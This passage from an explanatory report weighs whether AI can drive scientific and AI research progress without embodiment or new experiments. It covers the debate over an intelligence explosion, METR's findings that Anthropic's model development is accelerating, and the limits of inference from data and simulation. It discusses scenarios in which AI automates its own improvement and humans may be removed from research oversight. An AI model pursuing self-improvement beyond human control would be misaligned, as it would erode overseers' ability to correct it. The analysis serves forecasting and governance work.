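Mathematics offers better evidence, because the answer to an open problem can't be in a model's training data. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Shalyt and colleagues note that it did so by combining techniques from two fields of mathematics. They also cite Anthropic's model Fable, which found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when one set of polynomial formulas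 can undo another. The construction was obscure at first, but people later explained it geometrically and generalised it.

These results refute the broad claim that a system without a body can't have important new ideas. They also weaken one of Zahavy's supporting points. He cited 2024 findings that language models struggled to work out the rules of arithmetic, and asked how such systems could invent new physics.

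His main claim still stands, because he limits it to the physical sciences. He suggests that in mathematics, the structure of formal systems might play the role that sense experience plays in physics. The 2026 results also answered questions that mathematicians had already posed, using axioms they already accepted. Einstein had to choose both the question and the axioms, and a computer can't check by proof alone whether a new axiom is true of the world.

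Even so, "deduction" is a poor description of what the models did. Lean can check a finished proof, but it can't identify which construction to try. A person or model has to guess that a construction will work before proving that it does, and that guess is much like abduction.

### Concepts inherited from people with bodies

Defenders of embodiment can reply that these systems work with concepts that people with bodies wrote down. The linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez argued in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000) that people build even abstract mathematics from bodily experience, such as collecting objects and moving along a path. On this view, the Erdős result still depends on people who have marked out points and measured the distances between them. 张 reports a related point from Mullainathan, who called the result real conceptual progress, with some small new abstractions,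 but said it still drew together ideas already in the literature.

The reply is right about where the concepts came from. But on its account, a system can still produce important new ideas without a body, as long as people with bodies have written enough for it to learn from. Human scientists also depend on inherited concepts. Einstein got the mathematics of curved space from Grossmann, who had learned it from the work of Bernhard Riemann and his successors. AI systems already have this inheritance. By the reply's reasoning, lacking a body would limit them only where progress requires a concept that can't be built from anything people have recorded, and nobody knows how often that happens.

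Lacking a body probably matters least for AI research. Zahavy groups computer science with mathematics among the fields where something other than physical sensation could ground new ideas. A researcher trying to improve a training method also has the error signal that Einstein lacked, since every run of a model produces a score. Better chips and batteries depend on physics, but mostly on physics already in the textbooks. Improving them calls for new devices and materials far more often than for a new theory of space and time, and Shalyt and colleagues find that AI is already making discoveries in devices and materials.

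## The view that AI can improve itself inside a data centre

AI researchers work with code, data and chips, all of which an AI system can use from inside a data centre. Some researchers therefore think AI could take over most AI research and speed it up sharply without robots or new hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case. The co-authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Tom Davidson. They consider a software intelligence explosion possible but not certain, and want governments to prepare for one.

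The case depends on fast feedback. A better chip usually takes years to manufacture and install in a data centre, whereas a better model can start on the next round of research almost immediately. AI could also do the work of an enormous number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours. If 500,000 tokens is a day's work for one researcher, those chips could do the work of 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the calculation assumes that models as good as expert researchers would need no more computing power than today's models.

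### One cycle of research

Suppose an AI system proposes changing the order of a language model's training text. It writes the code and trains two small models with the same amount of computing power, one with the old order and one with the new.

It then compares how well the two models predict text that neither was trained on. At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a loss of about 1.39, and raising the probability to 1/3 would lower the loss to about 1.10. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, and in this example it would fall from 4 to 3. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods simply harness the intelligence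 that comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of data.

A lower loss in a small model is promising but not conclusive, because some changes help much more at one size than at another. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, for example, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones when they don't. The AI system therefore repeats the comparison at several sizes and extrapolates to the size of a leading model. If the predicted gain is large enough, the change goes into the full training run, which can take three months or more. The finished model can then propose the next change. Developers can also improve an existing model with further training, so they don't always have to wait for a full run.

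Every step of this cycle happens on chips. People still supervise it, but Claude was leading 26% of model research and development at Anthropic by August 2026, up from 1% in March.

The cycle also needs data. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that software progress means getting the same abilities from less computing power and less data, so it doesn't require more data. This follows from the definition, but past software progress happened while the supply of data was growing, and progress might slow if that growth stopped.

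### When progress speeds up

Better AI researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because researchers find the easiest ideas first and later ones take more work. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson combined both effects in one number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of useful work software does with a given amount of computing power. Progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

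For example, suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. Suppose the first doubling of cumulative effort takes 12 months. The next doubling requires twice as much work. If *r* is 1, there are twice as many researchers to do it, so it also takes 12 months. If *r* is 1.5, there are 2.8 times as many and they finish in 8.5 months. If *r* is 0.5, there are 1.4 times as many and they need 17 months.

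| *r* | Efficiency gain per doubling of effort | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

Software keeps improving when *r* is 0.5, but more and more slowly. With *r* at 1.5, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but they don't know how much progress would happen before then.

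Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate it at 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (90% interval 0.73 to 2.09). Ege Erdil and colleagues got 0.83 for computer chess. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these figures with a new estimate of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), based mainly on how quickly AI has become cheaper to run. Only the estimate for language models has an interval entirely above 1.

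Chan and colleagues calculate what such values would mean once AI did all AI research. In their model, the growth rate of software quality *A* is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β, where *E* is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *r* is λ divided by β. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Because *E* grows in step with *A* when AI does all the work, each doubling of *A* takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half. The calculation assumes that *r* stays constant and that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, slows research.

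The estimates of *r* could be too high or too low. The number of chips grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the gains attributed to research may have come from more computing power. In that case, the estimates would be too high for a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which would make them too low.

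### Signs of acceleration in 2026

No company has handed all its research over to AI, so nobody can yet observe the process that *r* describes. Researchers can check whether AI is already speeding up research that people and AI do together. METR spent 11 weeks studying this question at Anthropic between August and October 2026, at the company's invitation. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR studied internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

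METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

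In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged. When the internal models since then are included, the trend looks more like a lasting acceleration.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe which important evidence was missing. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year,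 but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would help most in judging whether the acceleration can continue.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company crosses it when its models' overall abilities improve at least twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the review and didn't see the redacted evidence.

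Cotra also calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A doubled pace doesn't show that the acceleration will compound. Each round of progress would have to speed up the next even without more chips or staff, but METR studied a company that was adding computing power. Chan and colleagues think AI's productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably getting close.

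A second piece of evidence is the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, which Pachocki published in November 2026. OpenAI had measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The usual formulas relating loss to model size and data would suggest a slowdown.

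Delayed human research and unused computing power, rather than AI doing research, could have caused the sudden fall. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this backlog caused the fall, the improvement should slow once OpenAI has used it up, whereas acceleration driven by AI could continue.

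Loss also misses some of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Conversely, OpenAI's loss shows a sharp break in trend that two general measures of capability don't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

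Progress also depends on how well AI chooses which experiments to run. Halving the computing power needed to reach a conclusion helps a researcher as much as doubling the number of chips. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems are better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking.

One test of this judgement gave more modest results. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and asked models which proposal in each pair was better. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, scored only 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, TASTE measures agreement with experienced researchers, and a model could disagree with them and still be right.

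### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, agrees that models are now helping to improve themselves, but expects the process to lose efficiency as it grows. In *Lossy self-improvement*, written for Interconnects soon after Karpathy's experiment, he predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

Lambert thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single measure, such as the loss, but a leading model has to do well on many at once. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. He also recalls that AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of AI models, caused excitement during his PhD but never changed his job.

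METR's assessment counts against part of this argument. Anthropic builds complete models, with all the competing aims Lambert describes, and still seems to have sped up. But METR measured the speed-up mainly on tasks with clear answers, where Lambert would expect it.

Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents at once. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 tasks a day to give them. AI could set the tasks instead, but he expects models to run into the same problem. Similar models also tend to come up with similar ideas, so many agents would repeat each other's work.

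This duplication is a serious problem for the calculation by Chan and colleagues. Their λ of 1.40 implies that doubling research effort would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which would mean that each researcher becomes more productive as others are added. Growth in computing power may have inflated their estimate of λ. Tadepalli's model instead assumes that doubling the effort can at most double the pace. If Lambert is right about duplication, 20 million copies of a model would contribute far less than 20 million different researchers.

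Lambert's last source of friction is that people will keep control of expensive computing power and argue about how to use it. He doesn't think the effect is large, and competition could weaken it. A professor interviewed by Field and colleagues expected that once people became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans".

A doubled pace at Anthropic is faster than linear progress, but it doesn't refute Lambert. As he says, the bottom of an S-shaped curve also feels exponential, and the 2026 data cover too short a period to distinguish an S-shaped curve from an exponential one.

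### The tasks left to people

The calculations with *r* treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that all contribute to the result. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and people do the rest. Efficiency is how much AI gets done on its tasks with a given amount of computing power.

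Suppose AI can do half the tasks and becomes infinitely efficient at them. The human researchers can then all move to the other half and put twice as much effort into it. If the tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, total research output could only double. Tadepalli allows extra work on one task to make up partly for a shortage of work on another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily it can do so, and 0 means not at all. The most that research could produce, compared with the human staff working alone, is

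1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do. With Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, the limit is about 6 times when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do nine tenths. Efficiency gains alone would therefore stall once they reached the limit. AI has to keep learning to do the tasks that people still do.

Capability gains alone would also stall, because they spread the same computing power over more tasks. Efficiency gains allow more AI researchers to run on the same chips, so they work like population growth.

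An explosion therefore requires returns above 1 for both capability and efficiency. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and, as already mentioned, 1.07 for efficiency. The capability figure comes from METR's measurements of the length of tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes just under half of the growth to software. Under the model's assumptions, each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

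On these figures, AI is taking over human tasks fast enough to keep the limit rising, and efficiency is more likely to hold progress back. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the plausible ranges, and 49% of runs produced an explosion, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. None of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The main efficiency data end in November 2025, so they miss nearly all the acceleration that METR and OpenAI recorded in 2026.

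The capability estimate depends on the assumption that AI automates tasks in order of length, but some short tasks might be among the last to be automated. For example, an experienced researcher may take a minute to choose which of two promising results to follow up, and that choice depends on the intuition that Lambert expects to remain the bottleneck. The model also leaves out the opposite possibility, that AI becomes so much better than people at choosing research directions that this alone drives an explosion. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave that possibility a prominent role in its 2025 forecast.

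### Gains beyond AI research

Everything measured here happened on computers. OpenAI recorded model loss on code, and METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Chan and colleagues accept that progress in fields such as biology might depend on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world. They also accept that even AI that was generally more capable than people might not speed up technology much, partly because of the slow experiments Kelly describes. After AI had designed a vaccine, people would still have to manufacture it and give it to each patient.

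Better judgement about experiments could help in those fields. Suppose a biologist's project would normally take 20 cell cultures, grown one after another for 20 days each. If an AI could reach the same answer with half as many, the project would take 200 days instead of 400. But skill at choosing AI experiments might not carry over to biological ones.

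## How much can be learned from existing data and simulation

A project needs fewer experiments if they are chosen well. A strong enough reasoner might do without most new experiments by learning more from existing evidence or by simulating experiments nobody has run.

### Yudkowsky's falling apple

In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI could learn more from limited evidence than its makers realize. The story represents the AI as the people of a world where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and over six weeks the changes spell out a grid of about four million bits. A second grid arrives ten years later, and more follow. After a few of these, physicists work out that the grids are pictures of objects in a five-dimensional space, and they find laws that predict how the objects move. The senders,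 who represent the AI's makers, are much less intelligent beings who seem to be running this world as a simulation and have no idea how much the people inside it have learned.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein learned only a tiny part of what his observations could have taught him. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. It would need three frames to see that the apple's speed is changing, because two show only how fast the apple is moving.

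Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Identifying the right one of a million equally likely hypotheses therefore takes at least 20 bits, and it would take 1,375 if each bit ruled out only 1% of those remaining. Yudkowsky thinks people learn far less from their data than this limit allows.

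The story's standard for ideal reasoning is Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that can be written as a computer program. It gives a program of *L* bits a starting weight of 2^−*L*, so simpler hypotheses count for more, and discards programs whose output conflicts with the data. No real computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs to check. Yudkowsky would bet that even a superintelligence will never come close.

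### Theories that fit the same frames

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that many theories fit the same three frames. The apple could appear to fall because masses attract each other, because the camera is on an accelerating spaceship, because the ground exerts the same force on everything, or simply because objects speed up when nothing holds them. To prefer Newton's explanation, the AI would have to suppose that something out of view is about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple.

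Once 20 frames show an apple falling with steady acceleration, further frames add little information. To test Newton's law of gravitation, the AI would need to see gravity change with distance, and it hardly changes over the height of a room. As an apple falls one metre, the Earth's pull on it grows by about three parts in ten million if gravity follows an inverse-square law, or about five parts in ten million if it follows an inverse-cube law.

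The AI could look instead for the attraction between two apples. Newton's law gives the force as *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *G* is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units. For two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart, the force is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. Dividing by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared, so in ten seconds each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres. If a pixel covers one millimetre, that is about 1/750,000 of a pixel. titotal forgot to divide by the mass and got an acceleration about 13 times too small, but the correction doesn't affect the argument. The same post estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times the attraction.

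Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between lead balls in 1798 with purpose-built apparatus. He hung a rod with a small lead ball at each end from a thin wire, so that even a very weak sideways pull would twist the wire. He then placed lead balls of about 160 kg near the small ones, which made the pull tens of thousands of times stronger than it is between two apples. He shut the apparatus in a room to keep out draughts and read it from outside through telescopes. An AI that only analyses webcam images can't rearrange matter to make an effect large enough to see, as Cavendish did, however good its analysis is.

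This reply doesn't quite refute what Yudkowsky wrote. He claimed that the AI would consider general relativity, but titotal takes him to mean that the AI would have good reason to believe it. A mathematician might write down Einstein's equations without seeing an apple. But to replace an experiment, the AI would have to know which of its hypotheses is true.

Some readers of the reply defended Yudkowsky by appealing to ideal induction. They suggested that the fundamental laws of physics might fit into less than a kilobyte of code, while a few pictures can hold megabytes of data. An ideal reasoner could also learn from shadows, from how water drops on the apple bend light, and from the fact that somebody built a camera.

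A hypothesis is a program that has to reproduce the picture, so it needs to describe the camera, the apple and the planet as well as the laws of physics. That description would be much longer than the laws, so an ideal reasoner might prefer a program with the wrong laws and a simpler description. For example, both pictures in the reply were computer graphics, and titotal points out that the code behind them included neither Newton's gravity nor general relativity.

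The codebreakers in *That Alien Message* also had an advantage over the webcam AI because, as an early commenter noted, each had spent a lifetime taking in rich sensory data before the first star changed.

Even an experiment built to test a specific question can fail to decide between two theories. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried in 1887 to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that physicists thought carried light. They split a beam of light, sent the halves in perpendicular directions and compared their travel times, with the equipment on a stone slab floating in mercury. They didn't find the difference they expected. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it become shorter, which would hide the effect. Einstein's special relativity explained the result without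 the ether. Lorentz's theory in its final form predicts the same measurements as special relativity, so a more precise version of the experiment couldn't have decided between them. Physicists chose Einstein's theory largely because it was simpler. This gives some support to Yudkowsky, because reasoning settled a question that more data could not.

### An AI that has read everything

An AI built today can look up general relativity instead of having to infer it from three frames, and titotal grants that no real system would be anywhere near as restricted as the one in the thought experiment. The important question for research is how much the scientific literature already implies that nobody has noticed.

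Existing data can sometimes be enough to test a new theory. In November 1915 Einstein used his new equations to calculate how much Mercury's orbit should shift, and the result matched a small discrepancy that was already known. Zahavy thinks this discrepancy was too weak a signal to lead an AI to the theory. The equations also predicted that the sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, which is about a two-thousandth of a degree and twice what physicists could derive from Newton's theory. No existing data could confirm that prediction, so astronomers had to photograph stars near the sun during the eclipse of 1919.

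In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go numb in the cold, often have unusually viscous blood. The two groups of papers rarely cited each other. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial published in 1989 found that it helped some patients. His discovery counts against Kelly's assumption that better reading wouldn't get biologists much further, and an AI could look for such connections across millions of papers. But doctors still had to give patients the oil to find out whether Swanson's hypothesis was right.

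### Why exact simulation fails

Simulation could replace an experiment if scientists know the laws involved, and for ordinary matter they do. Schrödinger's equation describes the electrons in a crystal or a drug molecule very accurately, but it is hard to solve. Electrons repel each other, so physicists can't treat them one at a time. They need a number for every possible arrangement of all the electrons.

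If a physicist divides space into 10 points in each of three directions, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, and describing its state takes 1,000 numbers. Two electrons take a million numbers, because each position of the first can occur with each position of the second. In general, *N* electrons take 10^(3*N*) numbers. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them and would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

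Density-functional theory avoids the problem by tracking only the density of electrons at each point in space. In the example, that takes 1,000 numbers however many electrons there are. But physicists have to approximate one term, the exchange-correlation functional, which accounts for how the electrons affect each other. *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026) describes this term as the main uncontrolled approximation in practical simulations. "Uncontrolled" means physicists can't make the error as small as they like just by running the computer longer.

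The resulting errors can be large. A material's band gap is a range of energies that its electrons can't have, and it determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. The simplest functional treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform cloud, and often underestimates band gaps by a factor of two or more. The GW method represents the interactions between electrons more fully. Mark van Schilfgaarde and two colleagues tested a refined version in 2006, and its band gaps were much more accurate but still off by about 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

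The better method also becomes expensive faster. The cost of the simple one grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, and the cost of GW with the fourth power. If 100 electrons take one minute with the simple method and 100 minutes with GW, larger systems take this long:

| Electrons | Simple functional | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
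| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Rough calculations are still useful for screening. A team looking for a new solar cell material can use them to rule out most of several thousand candidates and make only the rest. The team then needs far fewer experiments, but it still has to test the remaining candidates in the lab.

Nobody knows how good the approximations could become, and AI is already improving them. In 2025 Microsoft researchers introduced Skala, a neural network that supplies the exchange-correlation term. According to *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025), Skala is more accurate than leading hybrid functionals, a kind that requires more computation, across a broad range of chemistry that excludes metals such as iron. Its training data came from highly accurate calculations that are feasible for small molecules, so Skala can bring some of that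 accuracy to larger ones.

That is good evidence that AI can make progress inside a data centre, because a computer generated the data that improved the simulation. The method works only where accurate calculations are possible for some cases, and its results may not hold far from those cases. *Beyond the Ground State* (2026), which tests Skala on molecules that have absorbed energy, notes that Skala was trained mainly on molecules in their lowest-energy state.

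### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that prediction is limited even for someone who knows a system's rules exactly. He studies cellular automata. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and a fixed rule sets its next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Some of these rules produce patterns so complicated that Wolfram thinks the only way to find out what the row looks like after a million steps is to work through all of them. He calls this computational irreducibility.

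On Wolfram's account, science is possible because even irreducible systems have some features that people can predict with little effort. AI might be good at finding these features. Wolfram trained a network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of an automaton's behaviour, then gave it the first half of new patterns to complete. It usually predicted the simple regions correctly but the complicated ones only roughly. The network was tiny by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a leading model could do. Wolfram's argument depends mainly on the principle that nearly all complicated processes perform equally sophisticated computations, which nobody has proved in general.

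Even if Wolfram is right, irreducibility alone doesn't make experiments necessary. A computer that can't skip steps may still carry them out faster than nature does, and it can run a million steps of an automaton in seconds. Experiments become necessary when the simulation is slower than the real process, as an exact simulation of many electrons would be, or when nobody knows the starting state. For example, nobody can calculate the exact properties of a particular piece of silicon without measuring its impurities first.

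### Learned simulators outside their data

A neural network can also learn to imitate a simulation. It learns from examples to predict the result without doing most of the calculation, which makes it much faster than the simulation. But it may be wrong about cases unlike those examples.

In a demonstration by Wolfram, small networks trained on part of a regular wave, like the motion of a weight on a spring, reproduced that part well but couldn't continue it. Longer training hardly helped, and larger networks helped but didn't solve the problem. The networks failed to continue the wave correctly because many curves pass through the same points, and each network's design determined which curve it drew next. Training on a whole family of waves would fix this example, but then the network would be recognising a kind of curve it had already seen.

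Engineers have the same problem with much larger simulations. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2025) tests learned simulators on four industrial tasks: hot rolling, sheet metal forming, electric motor design and heatsink design. It finds that the simulators often become much less accurate when a part's dimensions fall outside the range in their training data. Methods for adapting them to new designs showed promise but didn't reliably fix this. *Test-time Generalization for Physics through Neural Operator Splitting* (2026) notes that accuracy also often falls sharply when a learned simulator is applied to new physical constants, new outside forces or new combinations of effects. Research often involves such changes, because researchers learn less from designs that closely resemble old ones.

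A model can predict new cases well without having learned the law behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model to predict planets' orbits. On planetary systems it had never seen, its predictions of planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. It produced wrong laws of gravity only when the researchers trained it further to predict forces, and the law was different for each set of systems. In one of these laws, the force didn't depend on distance.

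*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to how Vafa's team had set up the model. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels and had to learn from examples which labels stood for neighbouring positions. Liu's team used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The new model learned to fit an ellipse to each orbit, as Johannes Kepler had done in the seventeenth century. When the team also limited it to the most recent positions, the model began to represent forces, as Newton's theory does.

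Both of Liu's models can predict ordinary orbits, so good predictions of those orbits wouldn't show which one had found the cause. Their predictions would probably differ for a spacecraft that fired its engine halfway through an orbit. A model that had fitted an ellipse to the whole path would tend to continue the old ellipse, while one that used only the latest positions could follow the new course. Liu and colleagues think their changes are general enough to help with unknown laws, but they already knew which law they wanted the model to find. 张 reports that, for cases where nobody knows the law, Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the original orbit model, wants researchers to judge an AI's theories by their simplicity and by how much they explain, as well as by their predictive accuracy.

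### The measurements behind AlphaFold

The best-known case of computation replacing experiments is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape can take months or years, but AlphaFold often predicts it in minutes. Kohli (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, presents protein folding as one of science's "root node" bottlenecks, problems that slow progress on many others.

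AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from patterns in existing data instead of simulating how the protein folds. DeepMind trained the 2020 version on about 170,000 structures that biologists had measured, together with the amino acid sequences of many more proteins. The sequences help because parts of a protein that touch tend to evolve together. John Kendrew's team published the first protein structure in 1958, and when biologists opened a shared databank in 1971, it held seven structures, too few to train AlphaFold. AlphaFold therefore relied on about six decades of laboratory work.

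The evidence that AlphaFold worked also came from laboratories. It was shown to be accurate in CASP, a competition in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have measured but not yet published. Without those measurements, nobody could have known whether its predictions were correct or merely plausible.

Still, the measurements allowed DeepMind to release predicted structures for about 200 million proteins by 2022, more than a thousand for every structure used in training. The predictions tend to be less reliable for proteins with few known relatives. Repeating this success in another field would require a large store of consistent measurements, and many fields don't have one. The battery search by Ma and colleagues, for example, started with 58 measurements.

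### A test for when calculation is enough

One way to tell whether a question needs a new experiment is to check whether the theories that fit the existing data predict different answers. If they do, someone has to make a measurement that distinguishes between them. Otherwise, an experiment would add little. Different possible starting states count as different theories here, so a question about silicon with unknown impurities can require a new measurement even though physicists agree on the laws.

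The test gives different results for different questions about the falling apple. The spaceship, constant-force and Newtonian explanations all predict the same position for the apple in the next frame, so an AI could predict that frame without knowing which explanation is right. But only Newton's theory predicts that the apple would fall slightly more slowly at the top of a mountain, so finding out which explanation is right requires someone to take a measurement there with a sensitive instrument.

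The calculation also has to finish in time. If only an approximation or a learned model is fast enough, researchers need to check it first on similar cases, against measurements or more accurate calculations.

| Question | Do the theories that fit the data agree? | Can a computer find the answer in time? | What would settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will the next solar eclipse be? | Yes | Yes | Calculation |
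| How much does the sun bend starlight? (asked in 1915) | No | Yes | Observing an eclipse |
| What shape is a protein that has many well-studied relatives? | Usually | Yes, with AlphaFold | Often calculation, with some checks |
| What is a new crystal's band gap, to within 1%? | Yes, if the crystal is pure | Not reliably | Measuring the crystal |
| Does a new drug slow ageing over ten years? | No | No | A trial |
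| Does a new training method improve a large AI model? | Yes | Only by training the model | A computational experiment |

A better reasoner can shorten the process of choosing between competing theories. It can think of theories that people have missed, discard those that conflict with some forgotten result, and pick the measurement for which the remaining theories' predictions differ most. Physicists who study gravity, for example, need to repeat only the earlier experiments that could still change the answer.

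AI researchers know the rules and starting state of a training run exactly, because they wrote the code and chose the data. They usually still have to train something to find out the result, but an AI can do that entirely within a data centre.

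## Whether AI can learn real-world work without practising it

An AI that improved itself in a data centre might become a very good AI researcher and still be unable to run a farm or nurse a patient. In 2026 Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance group GovAI, and Tom Davidson of Forethought took opposite views of how quickly it could learn such work. Both think it would need data about each job, but they disagree about how much, and about whether AI could find a much better way of learning before it left the data centre.

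### Reed's case for practice

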